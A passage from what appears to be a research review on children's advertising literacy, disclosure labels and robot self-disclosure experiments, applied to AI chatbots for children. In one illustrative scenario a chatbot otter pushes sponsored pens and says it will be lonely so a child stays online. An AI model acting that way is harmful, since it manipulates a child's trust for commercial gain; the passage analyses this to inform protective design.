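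Researchers have paid less attention to whether children recognise particular tactics, such as free gifts and celebrity endorsements. Zarouali and colleagues expect that children aged 9 to 12 will become better at recognising that advertisers may use manipulative methods, and that teenagers can judge even hidden emotional appeals. They base this mainly on general findings about how children's thinking develops, and warn against assuming that teenagers can cope with newer forms of online advertising.

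The tactics work on children much earlier. In one study that Wilcox and colleagues cite, researchers watched parents and children in supermarkets. A premium offer, such as a small toy in the box, influenced almost half of the children who asked for a cereal.

No study gives a firm age for the last step, when children use what they know without being prompted. Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2020), in *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, describe children aged 8 to 12 as "cued processors", who know something about advertising but need an outside cue to bring it to mind. Advertising labels are meant to supply that cue. Adults do not always manage without one either. Moses notes that they often fall for misleading advertising even when they know full well that marketers present a biased picture.

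### The dispute over a safe age

The task force concluded from the age findings that advertising aimed at children under 7 or 8 is "inherently unfair", because children this young do not recognise that it is meant to persuade them and accept most of its claims as true. It recommended that the government restrict such advertising. In the 1970s, the US Federal Trade Commission had considered banning television advertising to young children, partly because of similar earlier research, but it dropped the plan after Congress threatened its funding.

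The task force drew on a 1973 study in which researchers sorted children aged 5 to 12 by their level of thinking. Those at the lowest level tended to have a poor understanding of why commercials exist. In another study it used, children's skill at taking someone else's point of view was the best predictor of whether they understood persuasive intent. Children who watched a lot of television understood that intent no better than others of the same age, so seeing more commercials does not seem to teach children what commercials are for.

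The evidence for an exact age is weaker. A meta-analysis of 23 studies found a correlation of 0.37 between age and understanding of advertising's intent, so age accounts for only about 14% of the differences in children's understanding. The task force objected that the analysis had mixed selling intent with persuasive intent, which may have blurred the result. *Development and Persuasion Understanding* reports that some theorists think cognitive development matters rather than age as such. If so, two 8-year-olds in the same class could need different protection.

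Sweden set a higher age than the United States, banning television advertising to children under 12. According to the Advertising Association, the government relied on research by Bjurström, who concluded that most children don't gain a fuller understanding of advertising's purpose until around 12 or later. The two ages differ partly because "understanding" can mean anything from a first grasp of the seller's purpose to a nearly adult view.

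Some critics reject the search for an age threshold. ChangeLab Solutions' *Implicit persuasion in interactive marketing* calls the threshold a "magic age" and argues that the discovery of implicit persuasion, which works without people's conscious attention, requires a new definition of fair marketing to children. Moses describes a study of children who played an online game built around a food brand. They recognised that the game was meant to persuade them and did not believe the marketer's claims, but still preferred that brand to its competitors.

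The wider evidence is inconsistent. Zarouali and colleagues cite some studies in which children with more advertising literacy wanted the advertised products less, some in which they wanted them more, and some that found no link. One of the studies that found less desire was *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?*, a 2009 survey of 296 children aged 8 to 12 by Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg. Boerman and van Reijmersdal describe research in which understanding persuasive intent reduced children's desire for products, while recognising the advertisement and understanding its selling intent did not. If that holds generally, teaching children only that "this is an ad" or "they want to sell you something" may not be enough to reduce their desire for the product.

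It is also hard to tell cause from effect in many of these results. A child who badly wants a toy may watch its commercials closely and so learn a lot about advertising, which would make it look as if knowledge increases desire.

All this is consistent with the task force's finding, since the task force never claimed that older children were safe. It said that a mature understanding develops no earlier than 7 or 8 and that researchers had yet to find the age at which children stop being unusually vulnerable. Its argument about fairness also doesn't depend on older children resisting advertising. A 10-year-old who understands a commercial and wants the toy anyway has at least had a chance to discount the message, while a 5-year-old has not. But anyone who uses 8 as the age at which protection can end is assuming, on poor evidence, that understanding protects children.

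### Why knowing is not enough

To use what they know, children have to remember it while something more interesting is going on, and then act on it. Both depend on executive function, the mental skills people use to control their attention, thoughts and impulses, which develop slowly through childhood and adolescence. Moses describes several points at which a child who understands advertising well can still fail to use that knowledge. A catchy tune or a bright animation can capture her attention and make it hard for her to turn to the price or the small print. If information comes too quickly, she may not be able to hold it all in mind. She may also decide that the claims are exaggerated but still buy the product on impulse.

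Decades of research have produced little evidence that understanding persuasion helps children cope with it. *Advertising Literacy and Executive Function* gives two possible reasons: researchers have confused selling intent with persuasive intent, and they have neglected executive function skills. Hoek (2020) found that one of these skills, inhibitory control (the ability to hold back a first response), plays an important role in countering the effects of advertising.

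Much children's advertising also makes few claims that a child could doubt. Its most common strategy is to associate the product with fun. Wilcox and colleagues give the example of a commercial in which Ronald McDonald dances, sings and smiles in a restaurant without mentioning the food. A child can know that McDonald's paid for the commercial and still feel warmly towards McDonald's. That feeling can also last after the child has forgotten the advertisement and can no longer be sceptical of it. Wilcox and colleagues cite a study in which children had forgotten an advertisement a week later but still had a positive attitude towards the product.

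Affection for the person selling can weaken the defence too. Boerman and van Reijmersdal studied children aged 8 to 12 who watched a YouTuber's sponsored video. They measured each child's parasocial relationship with the YouTuber, a one-sided bond with a media figure or character. Among children with a weak or moderate bond, those who understood that the video was meant to sell something thought less of the brand. Among children with a strong bond, understanding this made no difference to their opinion of the brand.

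That result is the closest in this literature to the case of a child with a favourite chatbot character. The strong bond seems to have protected the children's opinion of the brand. But the same experiment linked an understanding of selling intent with less desire for the product, so knowledge may still be useful. The experiment used a single video, so we can't tell from it what happens over months of daily contact.

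### Knowing what is speaking and knowing who benefits

The advertising studies used television, games and videos, so applying their findings to chatbots involves some guesswork. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) finds that existing work on persuasion knowledge suits advertising in traditional media and that other settings need further theory. Unlike a commercial, a chatbot can also adapt to the person it is persuading. Vonschallen (2026) proposes a model in which a generative AI agent's persuasive behaviour depends on its knowledge of itself, the user and the situation. The model is not specific to children, but a child who has spent weeks telling a chatbot about her hobbies and worries has given it a lot of information it could use to persuade her.

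Suppose a 10-year-old is making a comic with a chatbot that plays an otter. At the start, the otter told her it was an AI, not a person, and she believed it. Half an hour later, it tells her that Glimmer pens are its favourites and that her dragon would look amazing in them. The app's owner has a deal with the company that makes the pens.

The girl has to work out several things while she is trying to finish the dragon's wings. First, she has to notice that this is advertising. The otter recommends the pens in the same voice it uses to suggest ideas for the plot, much as Fred Flintstone recommends cereal, but without a commercial break to separate the advert from the story. Then she has to see that somebody wants to sell her the pens. The sellers are not the otter but two companies that she may never have heard of. She also has to see that the words "amazing" and "favourites" are there to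 make her want the pens, and that the chatbot has made the pitch harder to resist by mentioning her own dragon.

The otter's opening statement helps her with very little of this. If she remembers it, she may work out that a machine doesn't really have favourite pens. But she might also conclude that a computer has no use for money and so has no reason to trick her. She would be right about the computer, but the companies do have a use for money, so she would be wrong to trust the recommendation for that reason. To judge the advice, she has to understand both that the thing talking to her wants nothing and that somebody else wants something from her. With a human salesperson, she could attribute the words and the motive to the same person.

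At bedtime, the girl types that she has to go. The otter replies that it will be lonely without her and that the dragon's egg is about to hatch. She will easily see that it is asking her to stay. According to Moses, even a 3-year-old can recognise a simple attempt to influence what she does. But the girl may not recognise the commercial motive, because friends also ask each other to stay, and the message doesn't look like an advertisement, since it offers no product and mentions no price. To recognise that motive, she would have to know that longer conversations can earn the company money.

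A capacity disclosure that the otter has no feelings would at least contradict the claim that it will be lonely. She would not learn from the disclosure that the company benefits if she stays. Knowing that would give her a good reason to close the app, but she would still have to do it while tired and curious about the egg.

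## How well advertising labels for children work

Companies already attach advertising disclosures to content children enjoy, hoping children will see it differently. These are labels, spoken notices or symbols that identify the content as advertising, and researchers have tested them more than any other way of telling children what they are looking at. *A Path Toward a More Understandable Advertising Disclosure for Children* (Spielvogel, 2021) reviewed 19 studies, with participants aged 5 to 17 and mostly 9 to 11. The largest group of studies covered social media advertising, including videos by influencers, who have large online followings and are paid by companies to feature their products.

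In a typical experiment, researchers randomly choose which children see the label. All the children then answer questions such as whether the video contained advertising, usually on a scale from 1 ("no, certainly not") to 6 ("yes, certainly").

### Do children notice the label?

Van Reijmersdal, Rozendaal and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Disclosing Influencer Marketing in Videos*, used an eye tracker to measure how long children look at an advertising label. In Dutch schools, 272 children aged 10 to 13 each watched one of two six-minute videos, in which YouTubers promoted either Fanta or the frozen-food brand Iglo. Two-thirds of the children also saw a sentence, for ten seconds, stating that the brand was paying the influencer to advertise its products. On average, they looked at the sentence for 5.3 seconds when it appeared alone on a black screen before the video, and for 2.2 seconds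 when it appeared in a box at the top of the screen as the video began.

Symbols in the corner of the screen do much worse. *Can an Awareness Campaign Boost the Effectiveness of Influencer Marketing Disclosures* (Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Rozendaal, 2023) tested two symbols intended for Kijkwijzer, the Dutch system that warns viewers of things like violence and bad language. One symbol read "#AD" and the other showed an influencer holding up a product with a price tag. Each appeared for ten seconds at the top right of the screen and took up about a fifth of its height. Most participants did not remember seeing them. But when shown a still from the video and asked what the symbol meant, 84% of those who had received no explanation chose the right answer from a list of five.

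Three other experiments showed children a written sentence on a black screen for ten seconds before a sponsored video. Boerman and van Reijmersdal ran one, using the sponsored video described earlier. Hoek and colleagues ran another in a science museum in Amsterdam (*Testing the Effectiveness of a Disclosure in Activating Children's Advertising Literacy*, 2020). The third is in a Portuguese master's thesis by Carvalho, *Effects of Disclosures on Sponsored YouTube Videos on Children's Advertising Literacy* (2021).

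| Experiment | Participants | Label | Share of those shown the label who remembered it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boerman and van Reijmersdal | 112, aged 8–12 | Sentence before the video | 48% could write down roughly what it said |
| Hoek and colleagues | 258, aged 7–16 | Sentence before the video | 55% saw it and picked it from a list |
| Carvalho | 134, aged 10–12 | Sentence before the video | About 80% picked it from a list |
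| Boerman and colleagues | 623, aged 8–18 | Symbol in the corner during the video | 19% ("#AD") and 9% (influencer) picked it from a set of five |

Some of the variation comes from the questions, since picking a sentence from a list is easier than writing it down. All these figures are probably higher than they would be at home. The children knew they were in a study and would be asked questions, and most of the children in Carvalho's study watched the video as a class on a projector.

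### Do they then recognise the advertising?

Boerman and van Reijmersdal showed children a three-and-a-half-minute video in which a popular YouTuber cooks fish fingers with his girlfriend. Their results show how much depends on remembering the label. All the scores below except brand recall are averages on the six-point scale:

| Measure | No label | Saw the label, did not remember it | Saw the label, remembered it |
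| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognised advertising | 3.55 | 4.08 | 5.13 |
| Understood selling intent | 2.66 | 2.94 | 3.92 |
| Understood persuasive intent | 3.31 | 3.44 | 4.46 |
| Could name the brand | 56% | 67% | 93% |
| Liked the brand | 4.45 | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| Wanted the fish fingers for dinner | 3.54 | 3.23 | 3.39 |

Children who had forgotten the label, or never took it in, did not differ significantly from those who had not seen one. The right-hand column probably overstates the label's effect, though. Children were randomly assigned to see the label or not, but those who remembered it may be the ones who pay more attention to advertising anyway. The researchers therefore also compared everyone who had seen the label with everyone who hadn't. The gains in understanding were smaller but still there, so the label did have an effect.

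Hoek and colleagues found no effect from the label. In their video, a vlogger makes pizzas at a branch of a pizza chain and takes them to a school, where a class has to win its lunch by completing challenges. The researchers gave the children a questionnaire and had them sort words such as "buy" into "advertising" or "news" as fast as they could. They expected children who were thinking about advertising to sort the advertising words faster and more accurately. Neither method showed any benefit, and the children's age and general knowledge of advertising didn't change the result.

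Most of those children had noticed the label, so failing to notice it cannot explain why it didn't help. The researchers think the pizza chain was so prominent that children recognized the advertising without a label. On whether the video contained advertising, children without the label scored 4.65, compared with 4.88 for children with it. The label did help with the fish-finger video, where children without it scored only 3.55. In that video, the YouTuber named the brand three times and its packaging was visible for four seconds.

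The explanation is plausible, and the Dutch symbol study supports it. Participants in that study gave the sponsored videos 4.43 for advertising when no symbol was shown, compared with 2.47 for an unsponsored video. Carvalho's results fit the explanation less well. The video was entirely about one brand's school supplies, yet labels still raised the median score for recognising advertising from 5 to 6. Nobody has tested the explanation by showing children the same video with the brand more and less prominent, each with and without a label.

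Who discloses the advertising may also matter. *Disclosure of Vlog Advertising Targeted to Children* (De Jans and Hudders, 2020) compared a label from the video platform with a disclosure by the influencer in an experiment with 190 children aged 10 to 12. Both helped children recognise the advertising. But when the influencer added that the brand had not interfered with the video, the children understood less about influencer marketing and were less sceptical of it.

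The results are mixed. Of the 14 studies in Spielvogel's review that tested what children understood, nine found some benefit from a label and six found none. (One study is in both counts because the label improved one kind of understanding but not another.) Most of the benefits were in recognising advertising, which is the easiest step, and in two studies the benefit appeared only among children who remembered the label. The counts can't show how big the benefit is, because they give small and large studies the same weight and the studies measured understanding in different ways. The review covers research up to October 2020. The later symbol study, with 623 participants, found no gain in understanding.

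### Do they like the brand less or want the product less?

In the fish-finger table, children who remembered the label knew much more about the video's purpose than children who had never seen a label, but they liked the brand just as much and wanted the product about as much.

The label's total effect on children's desire for the product was a drop of 0.27 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Boerman and van Reijmersdal nevertheless report that the label reduced desire. They split its effect into separate paths. Along one path, the label raised children's understanding of selling intent by 1.24 points, and each extra point of understanding went with 0.56 points less desire, which multiply to a drop of 0.70 points. Along another, understanding of persuasive intent went with about 0.51 points more desire, though that figure could easily be due to chance. Two smaller contributions make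 up the rest of the total.

Another weakness of such results is that children were randomly assigned to see the label, but not to understand that the video was meant to sell something. A child who already dislikes fish fingers may be quicker to agree that a video is trying to sell them, in which case understanding the video's purpose did not cause the dislike.

The eye-tracking experiment found a similar pattern. Looking at the label longer was associated with recognizing it better, which was associated with understanding that the video was sponsored, then with a more critical view of the sponsorship, and finally with liking the brand less. Each link was statistically significant. But van Reijmersdal and colleagues found no direct effect of the label on understanding, and the estimated change in liking through the whole chain was only about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. A designer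 can use these results to find the weakest link, but a lawmaker who wants to know whether labels protect children should care more about the total effect, which was tiny.

Some experiments found clearer reductions in advertising's influence. In De Jans and Hudders' study, the platform's label weakened the video's influence on how children responded to the brand. Spielvogel's review describes a study of television advertising in which children aged 8 to 10 wanted the product less after a disclosure about manipulation than after no disclosure or one about commercial intent. The disclosure about manipulation reduced their desire by making them more critical of the advertising, but it did not improve their understanding of the advertisement's purpose.

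Boerman and van Reijmersdal also cite two experiments with advergames, which are online games built around a brand. In one, a label made children prefer the brand less, and in the other it made them less inclined to buy the product, but neither label improved their understanding of advertising. Perhaps a label can put children off by making them feel that someone is trying to trick them, even if it doesn't teach them about advertising.

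### When labels backfire

Labels can help children remember the brand. In the fish-finger experiment, the share who could name the brand rose from 56% without a label to 93% among those who remembered the label. In Carvalho's thesis it rose from 58% to 86%. Both labels included the brand's name, which gave the children ten extra seconds to read it. Boerman and van Reijmersdal also counted a child as remembering the label if the child wrote down something about the brand, so their 93% comes from a group selected partly for remembering brands. Companies pay for brand awareness, although children who can name a brand don't necessarily want to buy it.

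The most worrying result, which Boerman and van Reijmersdal draw from two experiments, is that a disclosure made children eat more of the advertised product and more snacks in general. In one of the experiments, *The effect of influencer marketing of food* (2019), Coates and colleagues showed some children aged 9 to 11 an influencer promoting a snack, with or without a disclosure, and showed others an influencer video about a product that was not food. They then measured how many calories the children ate of the promoted snack.

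Children who saw the label ate more, but Boerman and van Reijmersdal do not specify which group they were compared with. If the other children had watched the non-food video, the snack promotion could explain the difference, and the label failed to prevent it. If the other children had seen the same promotion without a label, the label itself led children to eat more. Either way, the label did not protect them, and this is one of the few experiments to measure what children did instead of what they said.

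Carvalho's thesis compared two advertising labels and found weak evidence that a label can increase purchase requests. The clear label stated that the video contained advertising paid for by Note, a chain of stationery shops. The vague one stated that the YouTuber and Note had created the video "with a partnership". Children who saw the vague label were more likely to say they would ask their parents for Note products than children who saw no label (p = 0.043, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time). Neither the clear label (p = 0.907) nor the two labels taken together (p = 0.227) made a statistically significant difference.

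With several comparisons in one study, a result at 4% is not surprising. Also, 121 of the 134 children came from six school classes, and everyone in a class was assigned the same version of the video. One class that especially liked stationery could have produced the difference. The thesis's summary lists more purchase requests as an effect of disclosure in general, which is more than these numbers support. The numbers do fit the idea that "partnership" sounds like a recommendation from two friends.

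De Jans and Hudders provide better evidence that a friendly disclosure can help the advertiser. When the influencer made the disclosure, the video had more influence on how children responded to the brand, and the children thought no worse of the influencer. Being honest about payment may make a speaker seem more trustworthy, which in turn may benefit the brand.

Boerman and colleagues give a similar explanation for an odd result in the symbol study. Participants whose video carried the influencer symbol were less sceptical about the sponsorship than those who saw no symbol (2.95 against 3.29) and disliked it less (2.92 against 3.30). The researchers cite earlier interviews in which young people did not much mind sponsorship but appreciated openness about it. But only 9% of the participants shown the influencer symbol remembered it, and it is hard to see how openness could win over people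 who had not noticed it. The differences may well be due to chance, since the symbols' effect on all the measures taken together was not statistically significant.

No single finding that a label backfired is strong enough to show that labels generally do harm. The more credible of these findings come from labels that sound open and friendly, which suggests that a label needs to warn children to make them more careful.

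### Affection for the person on the screen

The fish-finger label lowered children's opinion of the brand by helping them understand the sales motive, but the size of this effect depended on their parasocial relationship with the YouTuber. The estimated drop was 0.99 points if that relationship was weak, 0.63 if it was moderate and 0.06, effectively nothing, if it was strong.

Even the "strong" bond was mild. Boerman and van Reijmersdal asked children, for instance, whether they wanted to be like the YouTuber and whether they would be sorry if he stopped making videos. A strong bond meant an average score of 4 out of 6, or "yes, maybe". About 60% of the children said they never or almost never watched him. If a bond this mild can cancel the effect, a bond with a daily companion might cancel it more thoroughly, though nobody has tested this. The bond did not make the same difference to how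 much children wanted the product.

The researchers cite a similar result from a study of *The Oprah Winfrey Show*. Disclosing that an episode was sponsored made people less willing to accept Winfrey's claims about the product, unless they considered her highly credible.

Van Dam and van Reijmersdal (2019), in *Insights in adolescents’ advertising literacy, perceptions and responses regarding sponsored influencer videos*, held focus groups with 20 adolescents aged 12 to 16. The teenagers accepted sponsorship and felt compassion for influencers. They appreciated disclosures as long as these did not upset the balance between the video and its advertising. When a disclosure did upset that balance, they resented it and thought less of the brand. The sample is too small to show how common these attitudes are, but it suggests that designers may struggle to make a label that changes viewers' opinions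 without annoying them.

A blunt enough label may also weaken children's affection for an influencer, which can otherwise make warnings less effective. Boerman and van Reijmersdal describe an experiment on sponsored vlogs in which the words "Contains advertising!" made young adolescents dislike the advertising more. Those who disliked it more tended to trust the influencer less, and those who trusted the influencer less tended to feel less contact with them during the video.

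### Better labels and better-prepared children

If children miss labels, the obvious remedy is to design better ones. Spielvogel reports that the labels in actual use are rather small, rarely have bright colours and mostly consist of a symbol without an explanation. The studies in the review tried several improvements:

- **Designing with children.** A label based on children's own ideas helped 10- and 11-year-olds recognise advertising better than an existing label did.
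- **Showing it earlier.** For 8-to-10-year-olds, a label before a film clip worked better than one that stayed on screen throughout the clip.
- **Making it longer or more prominent.** Teenagers aged 13 to 17 did no better with six seconds than with three. A more prominent label did no better than a less prominent one for children aged 5 to 11.
- **Repeating it.** Two showings helped participants aged 9 to 15 to recognise advertising. In another study, with children aged 6 to 11, repetition drew their eyes to the product, and those who looked at it more understood less about its purpose.
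- **Explaining the motive.** Among 12-to-16-year-olds, a label that also explained what the advertising was for led to the best understanding of persuasive intent. The older participants also became more critical as a result, but the younger ones did not.

The evidence on spoken labels is less clear. According to Spielvogel's table, two studies compared written and spoken disclosures for children and found no difference, but Hoek and colleagues describe one of those studies as favouring the written version.

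Designing a label with children does not guarantee that it will work either. Boerman and colleagues developed their two symbols with children, parents and a professional designer, but most participants overlooked the symbols. Children can help make a label easy to understand, but it still has to compete with the video for viewers' attention.

The researchers also prepared some participants by showing them a one-minute animation before the sponsored video that introduced Kijkwijzer and the new symbol. The rest watched an animation about why a foot falls asleep. Among participants whose video then carried a symbol, 15% of the prepared group remembered it, against 12% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. More of the prepared group knew what it meant (92% against 84%). When asked what they had thought about while watching, 13% of the prepared group mentioned advertising, against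 3% of the others. That difference is real, but the animation was itself about advertising and had ended only minutes before. It did not make participants better at recognising advertising or more sceptical of it, and it did not make the symbols work better.

Boerman and colleagues suggest that one viewing may not have been enough, or that the animation contained the wrong information. A course of lessons might achieve more than a one-minute film. The researchers conclude that protection should not depend on labels alone, and that teachers, brands and video creators share the responsibility.

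### What carries over to chatbots

The findings about attention should carry over best to chatbots. A child who opens a chatbot to continue a story wants to get to the story, much as a child who opens a video wants to watch it. Children should therefore be more likely to notice an opening message shown alone on the screen than a small symbol beside the chat. A permanent label stays visible for far longer than ten seconds, but it usually sits at the edge of the screen, where children overlooked the Dutch symbols.

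If Hoek and colleagues' explanation for their null result is right, it would apply to identity disclosures too. A label can only inform people who don't already know what it says, so "I am an AI" should change most teenagers' beliefs about as little as the advertising label changed children's beliefs about the pizza video. It is more useful to a younger child who has never thought about whether an AI is a person, or to anyone talking to an agent that sounds convincingly human.

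Children may also find a label harder to use during a conversation. Boerman and van Reijmersdal suggest that labels did not improve understanding in the advergame studies because playing leaves children little attention for thinking about advertising. Talking to a chatbot is also interactive, so it may take up attention in the same way. The problem may be worse with voice assistants and talking toys, because a typed conversation lets a child pause for as long as she likes.

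The comparison with chatbots also fails in other ways. An advertising label interrupts a message and can come from someone other than the speaker, as when an influencer praises fish fingers and the platform warns the viewer. A chatbot that says it is an AI is labelling itself. If an otter character tells a girl that it is an AI, she hears the warning in a voice she has come to like, and the same character can also tell her that it will miss her.

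De Jans and Hudders' experiment is the most relevant because it compared a platform's warning with an influencer's own admission. The platform's label weakened the advertising, while the influencer's admission strengthened it. If chatbots work the same way, a child might trust a chatbot more because it admits to being a machine, and then believe more of what it tells her. That is a guess from one experiment about a human influencer. A company could avoid the risk by putting the statement on the screen outside the character's speech, where it would work more like a platform's label.

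An advertising label applies to only part of what a child sees, so she can discount an advert's praise for fish fingers and still enjoy its jokes. A disclosure that an AI is not a person applies to everything the AI says, including its jokes, homework help and sympathy, and doesn't indicate which of these she should treat with caution.

Advertising labels and AI labels also rely on different knowledge. An advertising label works by reminding children of what they already know about advertising, and many 8- and 9-year-olds have seen years of commercials. They have no comparable experience with machines that talk, so a nine-year-old reminded that the otter is an AI may remember only that computers are clever. "I am an AI" also doesn't disclose who paid, so a chatbot paid to recommend pens would need an advertising label as well.

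Unlike a label on a video, a chatbot can answer a child's questions. If she doesn't understand the statement that it is not a person, it can explain in simpler words. It can also repeat the statement when it matters, such as when she says she has no one else to talk to, whereas a label before a video appears once, at a time the designer chose for every viewer.

The advertising experiments are least informative about long-term effects. Van Reijmersdal and colleagues noted that all the studies on the topic had measured only immediate effects. Emotional dependence on a chatbot takes time to develop, and such experiments cannot show whether telling a child that the chatbot is not a person still makes a difference after a hundred conversations.

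## What changes when a machine tells a child what it is

A few research teams have gone further than the advertising experiments by telling children directly that they were facing a machine, then asking the children what they thought of it. Nearly all of these teams used robots that now look dated. Most of the robots could speak only prewritten lines, often chosen by a hidden person.

### The first attempts

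In the summer of 2001, 60 children visited MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to meet two robots. Kismet was a robotic head that made eye contact and babbled. Cog had a steel upper body, turned towards people and copied their arm movements. After 30 of the children played with Cog, its chief developer, Brian Scassellati, showed them the computers that ran it and the view from its cameras, then let them control it. Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues report in *Encounters with Kismet and Cog* that learning how the robots worked had little if any effect on whether children thought the robots were alive or how much the meeting meant to them.

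A 9-year-old whom the researchers call Blair first said that the robot Cog was alive because it moved on its own. After controlling its movements herself from a computer, she still said it was alive. When a researcher gently pointed out the contradiction, she said it had "felt more alive" this time, maybe because she got to move it. Turkle and colleagues compare the lesson to telling a child that her best friend's mind consists of electrical impulses and chemical reactions, which she may find interesting but which has no bearing on the friendship.

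The researchers call this work exploratory, and it is a weak test. It had no control group, and the researchers asked open questions, such as whether Cog was alive, so a child who was half as sure as before could still say yes. The lesson also explained how Cog worked but not what it lacked. Blair learned that Cog was looking at her because of her brightly coloured shirt, but she could accept that and still think it was pleased to see her.

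*Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar result from Bumby and Dautenhahn, who let children watch somebody program a robot and explained how it worked. The children still credited the robot with feelings and free will. But Bumby and Dautenhahn interviewed the children in groups and acknowledged that this may have influenced the answers.

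In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues had 22 children aged 3 to 7 play for about ten minutes with Tega, a furry robot. An experimenter introduced Tega to some children as "your new friend" and to others as "the robot", and changed nothing else. Afterwards the two groups described Tega in much the same way. Of the children who answered, 74% said that Tega could think, 94% that it could be their friend and 100% that it could be happy.

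A yes-or-no question cannot show a difference between groups when everyone says yes, and a study with so few children could only have detected a very large difference. The parents may have noticed a difference that the questions did not measure. Just over half of those whose child had met a "friend" remarked unprompted that the child was less shy or more talkative than usual, while none of the other parents did. The recordings of where the children looked are harder to interpret, because the "robot" group looked at Tega more during one task and less during part of another.

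Calling something a robot also discloses very little. The word gives a 4-year-old no information about whether it has feelings, and Tega went on to ask each child about favourite colours and what they did for fun.

### Fourteen interruptions in twelve minutes

Van Straten and colleagues suspected that the earlier teams had explained the wrong thing. A child can accept that people built a robot and still believe it has a mind. So they told children what the robot lacked, which is in effect a capacity disclosure.

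The analysis covered 144 children aged 8 and 9 at Dutch primary schools. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a humanoid robot that made small talk, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. For half the children, chosen at random, she explained something about Nao's limits. For the other half, she made remarks of the same length about topics such as colours, soccer and fairy tales. Nao said the same things to every child and never claimed to have feelings.

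The explanations covered five capacities that a machine would need to count as a person, on one philosophical account: intelligence, self-awareness, emotions, an identity of its own and an understanding of other people. After Nao asked about the child's favourite colour, the experimenter said that "robots don't have favorite things". Later she said that Nao is made of plastic and wires and "doesn't feel anything". She gave some explanations by demonstration. When she had the child answer "pizza" to a question about fries and pancakes, Nao had no suitable reply. When she turned Nao the wrong way round, it carried on talking as if nothing had happened.

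A second researcher then interviewed the children. Two of the measures concern the relationship. Closeness is how connected a child feels to the robot, and trust is the belief that it is honest and well-meaning. The group had already tested both questionnaires on children, in work that van Straten, Kühne and colleagues (2020), in *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation*, describe. All the scores below run from 1 to 5 except the last:

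| Measure | Explanations of Nao's limits | Unrelated remarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nao is alive (animacy) | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| Nao thinks, feels and chooses | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| Nao is like me | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| It felt like being with a person | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| Trust | 3.89 | 4.33 |
| Closeness | 3.75 | 3.89 |
| More like a human (1) or a machine (9) | 6.00 | 5.03 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the one in closeness.

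The children noticed the explanations. When the interviewer asked at the end whether the experimenter had told them these things about Nao, those who had heard the explanations scored 4.68 out of 5, against 2.25 for the rest. Advertising labels did much worse at getting noticed, but these explanations came from an adult who sat next to the child and interrupted every 50 seconds.

The largest changes were in beliefs about Nao, but some of them are little more than children repeating the lesson. The experimenter said that Nao "can't even think for itself", and minutes later the interviewer asked whether Nao can think for itself. Asking children to place Nao on a line between a human and a machine is a better test, because it calls for a general judgment. The explanations moved their answers by about one point on that nine-point scale. Even after all 14 explanations, the average child placed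 Nao nearer the middle than the machine end.

Trust fell by 0.44 points but stayed fairly high. The scores varied much more among the children who heard the explanations (a standard deviation of 0.94, against 0.53), so some children may have lost a good deal of trust and many none. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought Nao less honest and well-meaning, or felt that it had kept quiet about things the experimenter then revealed.

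Closeness dropped by only 0.14 points, which could easily be chance. But this doesn't prove that closeness stayed the same, because the scores varied enough that the true drop could be anything from zero to nearly 0.4 points, almost as much as trust fell. The researchers' explanation is that children of this age also feel close to television characters, animals and imaginary companions, so a friend doesn't have to be human or even alive. This fits well with the earlier evidence on pretend friends.

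### When the robot does the talking

The researchers had an adult give the explanations because children find an adult more credible than a robot, and because a robot that explains its own lack of self-awareness seems self-aware. But a chatbot or a talking toy usually has no experimenter beside it, so it has to make the statement itself.

In *The wizard and I* (2022), a later experiment by van Straten's group, 168 children aged 7 to 10 each met a Nao robot once. Some could see that a person was operating it, while others could not. In both groups, Nao described itself to some children but not to others. Children who knew about the operator thought Nao less autonomous and less human-like. The only effect of Nao's self-description was that children thought it less similar to themselves. Neither the visible operator nor the self-description affected how alive they thought Nao was, how close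 they felt to it or how much they trusted it.

The researchers included the self-description because a robot that talks about itself may encourage children to see it as a social being. It was not designed as a warning, so the result does not show that an identity disclosure failed. The result for the open operator is still informative, because a child could know that a person was working the robot, which is about as plain a disclosure as one could devise, and feel just as close to it.

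*Transparent robots* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2023) is the experiment closest to a talking product telling children what it is. The researchers describe it as the first to test the effects of a robot itself giving children this kind of information. The study involved 276 children aged 8 to 10. The robot told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Those children felt less close to the robot and trusted it less than the children who were not told.

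One proposed reason for the loss of trust in 2020 was that Nao seemed to have been hiding something, but the robot in this study described its own limits and lost trust anyway. In the advertising research, an influencer's own admission made a video more persuasive, which raised the worry that a chatbot might gain trust by admitting it is a machine. This robot did not gain trust, but its statement was mostly about what it could not do. A bare "I am an AI" could still lead a child who thinks computers are always right to trust a chatbot more.

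*Transparent robots* also reports how the explanation had its effect. It made children see the robot as less human-like, which was associated with less closeness and less trust. It also made them see the robot as less like themselves, which was associated only with less closeness. The evidence for how the effect came about is weaker because, as in the fish-finger experiment, the researchers could randomly assign which children heard the explanation, but not which believed it.

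### Why the results differ

| Study | Children | What they learned | Who told or showed them | Closeness or friendship | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turkle and colleagues | 30, mostly aged 8–13 | How the robot works | Its developer | Little or no change | Not measured |
| Kory Westlund and colleagues | 22, aged 3–7 | "The robot", not "your new friend" | An adult | No difference | Not measured |
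| van Straten and colleagues | 144, aged 8–9 | What the robot lacks, and that it is a machine | An adult | No clear difference | Lower |
| *The wizard and I* | 168, aged 7–10 | The robot's description of itself | The robot | No difference | No difference |
| *Transparent robots* | 276, aged 8–10 | What the robot lacks, and that it is a machine | The robot | Lower | Lower |

The most attractive explanation for the difference is what the children were told. Trust fell in the two experiments where children heard what the robot lacked, while studies where they heard only how it worked or that it was a robot found little effect. An 8-year-old who already knows that Nao is a machine may still not know that it doesn't feel anything.

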